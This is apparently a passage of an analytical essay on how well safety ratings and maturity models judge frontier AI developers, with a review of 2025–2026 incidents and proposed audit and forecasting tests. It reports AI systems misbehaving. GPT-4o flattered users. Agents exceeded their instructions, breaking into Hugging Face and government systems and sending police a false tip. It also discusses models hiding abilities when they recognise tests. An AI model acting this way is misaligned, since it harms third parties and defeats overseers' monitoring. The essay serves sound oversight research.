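Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that did not complete the survey. They ranked below all five companies that did. If completing the survey were unrelated to the grades, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives the reviewers more evidence, and completing the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect how much they cooperated with the institute.

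xAI shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. It failed to submit a response for the first time since the first edition, and its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. The reviewers also criticised it for serious reported harms from its Grok chatbot, so the missing survey is at most part of the reason. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

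The area closest to preparedness for emerging risks is existential safety, which covers a company's plans for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies got an F. The other three did better mainly because they had published more safety research and supported more outside researchers. Much like SaferAI's criterion on unknown risks, these grades reveal a weakness in the industry but give little indication of which of the six would cope better with a new danger. One reviewer raised the central issue under risk assessment, complaining of "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

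The index compares some policies with what companies have done, which makes it clearly better in that respect than a rating of documents. In July 2025 the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and advised other companies to publish theirs as a fairly easy way to improve their scores. A year later Anthropic had published its policy too, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details. The index may have encouraged this, although press coverage and new laws during that year could also explain it. But the reviewers found that several companies' treatment of staff did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

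Including a company's record makes the grades more informative today, but it would make it harder to test later whether they predict incidents. The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, and a company with many incidents this year will probably have more than average next year. The grades could therefore predict incidents even if the rest of the assessment did not. Accident rates cause the same problem in Fleming's safety culture ladder. Researchers could avoid it by testing the other five areas separately.

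Grades have varied more among low-scoring developers than among those at the top. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three editions, while DeepSeek scored 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47. Changes in the evidence, the indicators or the reviewers' standards seem more likely to explain much of DeepSeek's movement than a large improvement in five months followed by the loss of most of that gain.

### Whether the ratings agree

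Five companies appear in both ratings, which allows a rough check of convergent validity. The table below shows each company's rank among the five, with its score in brackets. The middle column comes from the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
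| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 (2.31) | 2 (2.28) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 5 (1.10) | 4 (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 (2.08) | 3 (2.01) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 4 (1.17) | 5 (0.65) |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n companies and no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

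Meta and Google DeepMind are each one place away from their positions in the summer 2026 order. The squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Meta is two places away from its position in the winter 2025 order, and Google DeepMind and xAI are each one place away from theirs. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 0.7.

Five companies are too few for either correlation to prove much. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.9 in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.7 about 23% of the time. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because with five companies only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be.

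The correlations are also sensitive to small changes in scores. Meta led Google DeepMind by one point in SaferAI's study. A criterion of average weight counts for about 1.5% of the total, so raising Google DeepMind's mark on one such criterion from 10% to 75% would have closed the gap. If the two companies had swapped ranks, the correlations would have been 1.0 and 0.9.

Stelling and colleagues explain that they put Meta higher than others do because its framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute also considers published research, test results and the company's conduct. This explanation is convincing. The two ratings partly measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong.

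Agreement between the Future of Life Institute's ratings and SaferAI's is weak evidence because the two are not fully independent. In its safety frameworks area, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had supplied, although its own reviewers did the grading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared assumptions, as with maturity models copied from the same source. The overlap directly affects only one of the Institute's six areas, but that area is the one most similar to SaferAI's study.

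SaferAI scored documents from 2025, so the winter 2025 index is the fairer comparison, and it gives the lower correlation. The closer match with the 2026 order doesn't show that SaferAI's scores predicted outcomes such as a missed danger or a serious accident, because a later grade is another opinion about the companies. xAI's fall also had causes that had little to do with its framework.

A third rating differs more sharply. On the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on several aspects of safety. Stelling and colleagues cite its overall scores as 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, although the two companies score almost the same in their own study. One AI Lab Watch category is fairly close to risk anticipation. It covers whether a company is planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and that safety proves difficult. In July 2025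 Google DeepMind led that category with 26%, Anthropic had 14%, and OpenAI had 0%. But in SaferAI's study, OpenAI had the highest score of all twelve companies for risk identification.

A company can be good at describing known risks and bad at planning for sudden progress, so both ratings might be right. But someone looking for the company best prepared for a new danger would get a different answer from each. AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, is not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's ratings, because the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in grading existential safety.

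### Maturity models for companies that use AI

Most recent schemes called AI maturity models rate businesses that use AI, such as a bank that lets AI agents handle customers' requests, rather than AI developers. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) presents one with five levels. It covers four scales of use: a single agent, a group of interacting agents, a team of people and agents, and a fleet of agents.

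Telukunta and colleagues give the weakest of the four scales most of the weight in the total, because they think strength at one scale cannot make up for weakness at another. For example, a business may have tested each agent thoroughly and still have no way to stop a mistake from spreading between agents. This is a less strict version of Grim's weakest-practice rule, with a better justification than hers. SaferAI's weighted average, by contrast, lets strong governance compensate for having no way to find new risks.

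All 35 deployments scored from public evidence fell in the lowest maturity band. Businesses probably publish even less about how they supervise their agents than AI developers do about their models, so some of those scores may be low because little was published. Either way, the maturity model does not yet distinguish good users of AI from bad ones.

Telukunta and colleagues also describe a rival, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels in twelve areas. Its supporting evidence comes from simulations in which organisations with higher maturity had fewer incidents. This is limited evidence, because the results depend on what the simulations' designers assumed about maturity and incidents.

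Researchers could eventually get much better evidence than that for maturity models aimed at businesses that use AI. Thousands of businesses use AI agents, and the agents' failures, such as a wrong refund or a deleted file, are frequent and often easy to count. Researchers could test a business's score against its later failures, much as they did with software defects. The same test would be harder for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the harms that matter most are rare or have never happened. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses governance readiness in 24 countries, a larger sample, but it rates governments instead of developers.

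The practices differ as well. A bank can limit which accounts an agent can reach, require a person to approve large payments and switch the agent off, but it has no control over what the model learns in training or whether the developer releases it. If the model has a dangerous ability that its developer never noticed, a bank at the top maturity level might limit the damage within its own systems, but it could do nothing about the model's other users.

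## What developers did and what went wrong in 2025 and 2026

Anyone who rates a developer by its documents assumes that the company will do what it has written and that it has written about the right risks. Events in 2025 and 2026 tested both assumptions. Developers missed or withdrew several important promises. But the company or an outside reviewer had already named most of the problems that appeared, in general terms, and preparation tended to fail later, in testing and monitoring. These cases can show how preparation fails, but not how often.

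### Promises broken and promises rewritten

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed its own deadline. In a draft framework in February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version within three months. In May, Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that it had failed to do so. In July the company released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the safety report that leading developers normally publish with a new model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The final framework and the company's first model card came out in August.

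The deadline was easy to check because it was a date. It is harder to tell whether xAI also broke its draft framework by releasing Grok 4 as it did, because the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development" and outsiders don't know when work on Grok 4 began.

xAI (2025) still used numerical thresholds in the August version, but at least one was very lenient. The company would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

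By June 2026, xAI (2026) said it continuously evaluated whether "emerging risk domains" were serious enough to need new controls. xAI had scored 0% for identifying unknown risks in SaferAI's study, and a scorer could now fairly give it some credit. But writing that statement took almost no effort, and outsiders can't see how much evaluation xAI's staff do.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

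Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its AI safety pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who thought unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

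Competition alone is a weak reason for dropping this promise, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing. Anthropic's better argument is that it had hoped the industry would agree on the risks by now, and this has not happened. If a pause would only let less careful developers take the lead, keeping the promise could do harm. How much harm depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI later stopped some of its training for a week or two at a time and remained a leading developer, but the old policy could have required Anthropic to stop for much longer.

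In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned commitments that people relied on. He also describes the defence by Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made those commitments. Karnofsky considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He may be right that rigid rules become outdated in such a fast-moving field. But a company can't break an aspiration, so an assessor has less to check when judging whether it keeps its word.

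If Anthropic never reached the point at which its old policy required a pause, it did not break that policy. But a regulator who had counted on the pause would still have lost the commitment, probably when pausing was about to become expensive. An assessor who compares a company's conduct only with its latest policy would miss this, and would rate companies that revise their promises more readily as better at keeping them.

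Most of what Anthropic kept or added in version 3.0 concerns documents and procedures, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. The risk reports have been useful, although such requirements seem easy to satisfy on paper without improving safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical at first but changed his mind when Anthropic disclosed alarming facts in the August 2026 report that it did not have to disclose.

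Other companies have also backed away from commitments to halt development, which METR found were common in published safety policies. In July 2026, Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to read their harsher language with some caution, though the change in Anthropic's policy is not in dispute.

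### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and went along with whatever they felt or proposed, including anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

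OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of an update that made its model more sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, and the model learns to give replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery. It probably also weakened the main signal, which had held flattery in check. Other changes in the update may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, much like the changes to the well plan on Snorre Alpha.

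OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Its frontier safety framework dealt with more extreme dangers, such as biological weapons, but its published guide to model behavior explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass before release.

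Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' doubts and began the release on 24 April. It tried to limit the damage with new instructions to the model late on 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day.

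An assessor who visited OpenAI a month earlier would have found expert testers, trials with users, a written standard and relevant research, all of which would rightly have raised its maturity level. The assessor would also have needed to think to ask what happens when the testers are uneasy but the metrics are good. The right answer to that question looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time. The testers may have had similar doubts about versions that turned out fine, and a company that held back every update on a vague feeling would release very little.

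Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It also admitted that it had paid too little attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. This growing use was the emerging part of the risk. OpenAI did not need to foresee it perfectly, because it could withdraw the update within days. Quick detection after release is a decent substitute for foresight when a company can undo the harm, but it would not help much if a model had already taught someone to make a weapon.

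### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. People had worried for years that agents might do things nobody had authorised, and by early 2026 outsiders were examining this risk inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published shortly before the summer, lists loss of control among the risks it covers.

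Although OpenAI had named the risk, its tests before deployment missed new kinds of failure. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff saw these failures after a limited number of them were given access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

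The cautious internal release exposed the problem before customers had the model. The new tests should catch the kinds of failure that staff have already seen, but they may again fail to cover the next kind.

In a separate incident that summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had until then focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as its largest training runs and staff use of its most capable models, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. This was a sensible way to use limited resources, but it made the monitoring depend on OpenAI's guess about where trouble would start.

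OpenAI then widened the monitoring. Under the new procedure, automated detectors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes this procedure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

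These measures did not end the problem. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). According to the magazine Information Age, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

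OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. A month earlier, the company had announced new controls to keep risky work off the internet. An assessor in August could have accurately recorded that OpenAI had responded to the Hugging Face breach, as Statoil had to the Snorre Alpha blowout. The second lapse suggests that a corrective action is weak evidence of preparedness until someone has tried to defeat it. It doesn't prove that the new controls were badly designed, because OpenAI had said in August that the work was unfinished.

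Beaumont also reports that OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In April 2025 OpenAI had overruled testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, so the delay is encouraging evidence that people inside the company can now stop a release. It is less conclusive because OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure to look responsible.

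Anthropic also had incidents. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two months later, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction*). Neither had much effect, because the visa forms were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam. The incidents were months old, and Anthropic had apparently found them only recently, while searching old logs, so it probably did not know about them when it defended its safeguards in August.

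### A threshold that led to action

Frontier safety frameworks work best when the company has named a specific danger and decided in advance what to do about it. OpenAI's handling of cyberattacks is the clearest example from this period:

1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.
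2. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could reach High, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported.
3. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber abilities.
4. It then applied its strictest security to work involving Astra and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

Around this time OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

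This is evidence that a framework can change what a developer does. OpenAI accepted delays and considerable expense because of a danger that had not yet caused the catastrophe its framework described. However, only some of the safeguards were ready. The company began defining stricter security requirements only after the Hugging Face breach, and significant work had to stop until staff could move it to systems that met them. The breach also makes it hard to tell how much the threshold achieved by itself. OpenAI describes the breach and the evidence about Astra as separate developments, but says both made the work more urgent.

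A threshold can also lead to the right safeguard and still leave people exposed if that safeguard has gaps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that by October 2025 Anthropic's policy had come into force mainly against serious misuse by humans. One safeguard against such misuse is a classifier, an automated filter that looks for dangerous requests or answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. During those months, an assessor could have confirmed that Anthropic had named the danger, set a threshold and listed the filter as active, but would have found the gap only by testing the filter in the right place.

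### A speed-up just below the line

Anthropic had also prepared for the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone was ready for them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic meets it if two things are true:

- The company observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
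- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

In May 2026, well before the threshold became an issue, an outside reviewer, METR (2026), assessed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. It also found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence supported it.

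In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two, and the estimates turn out to be very close to the threshold:

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
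| Anthropic's private version | Just under 2, but plausibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | About 2 |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the last of these. If the figure of 1.97 was about as uncertain, there was nearly an even chance that the true speed-up was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. Its public statement was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

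The disagreement was mainly about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing to securities regulators that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

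So Anthropic anticipated this risk, chose a number in advance and gave outsiders the data to challenge its reading of that number. Few of the organisations rated by maturity models have done as much. But Anthropic also decided how much of the challenge the public could see. METR could share its overall conclusions, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent a second team from checking METR's reasoning.

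Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review, which covered the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms for future reviews. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest once factories lost this kind of control. Anthropic seems to have used its veto power well, but outsiders would not know about a review that a company had stopped.

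### Why an open company can look worse

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index, yet nearly all of these incidents happened at one or the other. xAI, which broke the clearest promise, was near the bottom of both. These results don't test the ratings, because three companies are too few and the raters already knew about Grok 4's missing report when they scored xAI. It is more telling that Anthropic's overall score in the index barely moved between the winter and summer editions, although the company dropped its pledge to pause in between. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the loss, but a reader who looked only at the total could not tell that anything important had changed.

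Incident counts are even harder to interpret than ratings. A company that deploys more agents will have more incidents, even if each agent is equally safe. The public also sees only the incidents that somebody first found and then chose to publish. Two invented companies show how much this can matter:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 20 | 60 |
| Share that the company finds | 80% | 20% |
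| Share of those that it publishes | 100% | 25% |
| Published incidents | 16 | 3 |

Company B has three times as many incidents, but its public record looks about five times better. Countries that tested widely for COVID-19 similarly looked worse by comparison because they found more of their cases. Anthropic's record also looked better before the company searched its old logs, even though its agents had already sent the false tip and tried to fill in the visa forms.

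Compulsory reporting fixes only part of this. Kahn reports that after Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. In the example, such an order would raise Company B's reported total from 3 to 12, still below Company A's 16. It would also give Company B a reason to search less. If Company B found only 10% of its incidents instead of 20%, it would have only 6 to report and would still fully comply with the order.

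## What a test of risk anticipation would need, and whether it could be validated

Even if every developer found and reported all its incidents, a researcher would struggle to show that a rating predicts them, because there are so few developers. The Future of Life Institute graded nine in the summer of 2026. Suppose a researcher ranks those nine by score and again by the harm they cause over the next few years. The correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, which means each company's two ranks could differ by roughly two places. Few maturity scores have predicted outcomes that well. Of the 18 correlations that El Emam and Birk calculated for software projects in larger organisations, only one was above 0.7. If the true correlation between a rating and later harm were 0.5, the rating would be quite useful, but a study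 of nine developers would fail to detect the correlation about three times in four. The researcher would need around 30 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Validation is harder when disasters are rare, because most developers will have none. If exactly one of the nine developers has a disaster, and it is the one with the lowest rating, that is almost the best possible result for the ratings. But there is a one-in-nine chance that meaningless ratings would also put that developer last.

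### Counting disasters, or something more common

Following the companies for longer does not help much. Suppose that poorly rated developers have a 2% chance of a disaster each year and well-rated ones have a 1% chance. The number of developer-years a researcher needs from each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Nine developers would take more than 500 years to supply both groups, and about 70 disasters would occur in that time.

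Near misses and minor incidents are much more common. If poorly rated developers have ten a year and well-rated ones have five, the same kind of calculation gives fewer than five developer-years per group, which nine developers could supply in about a year. However, this assumes that developers with the same rating have the same underlying rate, and one company may have more incidents simply because it runs more agents. Counting more incidents measures each company's rate more precisely, but the researcher still has only nine rates to compare, so the threshold of 0.7 applies again.

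The minor incidents also have to share causes with the disaster. An agent that gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's computers plausibly shares causes with a model that escapes human control, but a chatbot that invents a quotation probably doesn't. American nuclear regulators estimate how likely each near miss was to end in a damaged reactor core, so that serious ones count for more. They can base those estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves, but similar estimates for AI agents would be mostly guesswork.

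The law does not yet require developers to report the right incidents either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A researcher who relied on California's reports would overlook one of the most informative near misses so far. In October, the White House's AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That may produce a fuller record, although developers can report only the incidents they detect.

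Comparing two independent searches of the same logs gives an estimate of how many incidents a company has missed. If the company's team finds 40 incidents, an outside team finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the company's team has found two-thirds of the outside team's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 in total, so it missed about 20. Biologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low when some incidents are hard for both teams to spot, as those involving a new kind of danger are likely to be. Still, the method would distinguish a company that has few incidents from one that barely looks for them.

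### Auditors inside the company

Assessors can test risk anticipation without waiting for an incident, either by looking at how a developer handled earlier warnings or by giving its staff a problem and watching what they do. The first method requires much more access than SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute has had.

The most detailed proposal comes from AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026 to promote independent audits, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four "AI Assurance Levels":

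| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Obvious gaps between policies and documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2 Moderate | Months; decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments, repeats of some company tests | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
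| 3 High | Several years; full access to models, and to relevant staff and messages | Most concealment; large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

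Brundage and colleagues assumed large investments soon after January 2026 when they gave dates for levels 3 and 4. They loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could learn much about risk anticipation. Its records include logs of problems that staff raised with their managers. For each warning from the past year, an auditor could work out how long it took to reach someone who could delay a release, and whether that person changed anything in response. This would show whether the company uses its capacity to notice risks. A company could evade this test by discussing awkward warnings only in person, so the auditor would have to compare the logs with what staff say in interviews.

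Companies can also mislead an auditor without trying. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company controls its best-known product well but miss a riskier model that only its own staff use. They also warn about "configuration drift". If a company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter a week after the audit, the findings may no longer hold even though the model is the same. They propose auditing the whole company and monitoring it between audits.

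### Forecasts that someone can score

Developers could also forecast their models' dangerous abilities, and an outside body could check the forecasts later. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are three forecasts from an invented developer:

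| Event within a year | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a certain cyberattack exercise unaided | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| An agent gets out of a test environment | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A model helps novices pass a certain laboratory test | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The forecasts' average score is 0.51, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by always answering 0.5. But three questions are far too few to judge a developer, because a good forecaster can easily be unlucky three times.

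The attraction of this score is that exaggerating does not improve it. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the score they should expect is:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if they state what they believe. A maturity score doesn't discourage misreporting in this way, since a company can often raise it by describing its practices more favorably.

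Forecasts also provide data quickly. Suppose one developer's long-run average score would be 0.20 and another's 0.25, and that the gap between them on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25. About 200 questions would give an 80% chance of telling them apart. The real number would be higher, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI as a whole improves, so a developer that guesses the pace right will get many of them right together.

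The Brier score works badly for the events that matter most. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 2% can expect a score of 0.0196, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.02, a difference far too small to notice. A logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who called the catastrophe impossible, but only after it happens. It would be better to ask about warning signs with middling probabilities, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by June.

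A developer could inflate its score by picking easy questions, forecasting results it has already seen in private, or delaying a test until after the deadline. An outside body would therefore have to write the questions, collect sealed answers before the tests begin, and run the tests itself.

Test questions can also cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. A partial solution is to have each developer list ten kinds of incident that have never happened but might happen in the next year. A panel would later check how many of the new kinds of incident that occurred were on the list. The limit of ten stops a developer from listing everything, and the panel would have to reject entries as broad as "an agent causes harm". This would come closest to measuring imagination, though a year might bring only a few new kinds of incident.

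### Exercises nobody has announced

In an unannounced exercise, an outside assessor and one or two senior people at the company agree to plant signs of a problem. They might add logs in which an agent hides part of its work, or have a tester report that a model seems subtly wrong. The assessor then records whether anyone notices, how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop a release, and what that person decides.

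The exercise should continue until the developer decides what to do about the risk. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about a version of GPT-4o, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI would have passed an exercise that ended when someone noticed the problem. The pandemic index had a similar gap, because it recorded whether countries held exercises but not how well they performed.

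The results would be rough at first. If a company catches 14 of 20 planted problems, its measured detection rate is 70%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Distinguishing a company that catches 70% from one that catches 50% would take about 90 planted problems at each. Planting that many in one year would waste a lot of time, and staff might start to assume that real warnings were drills. Planting a few each quarter and waiting several years before comparing companies would be more sensible.

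Executives who know about an exercise may tip off their staff, and staff who have been through several may learn to recognise a planted problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of preventing deception in AI safety evaluations. The deception could come from the company or from the model itself, which may behave better than usual or hide an ability if it recognises a test.

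Regular unannounced inspections appear only at the highest of AVERI's four levels, alongside tamper-proof records and hardware checks that do not fully exist yet. That technology is for catching a company determined to cheat. A cooperative company could start these exercises now, because planting a log file requires none of it.

### Replaying an old surprise

An assessor could also use a danger that has already appeared. The assessor collects only the documents, complaints and test results that a company had before anyone understood the danger, and gives them, one week at a time, to a risk team at another company. If the team raises the alarm in week 3 and the original company noticed in week 9, the team recognized the danger six weeks earlier.

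Hindsight is a difficulty, because staff who have read about ChatGPT's flattery will recognise it. Changing the names would fool few people who work in the field. Incidents that companies have reported in confidence would be better material, since teams elsewhere would not know about them. The White House and California may now be collecting suitable cases, though companies would have to agree to let others see them.

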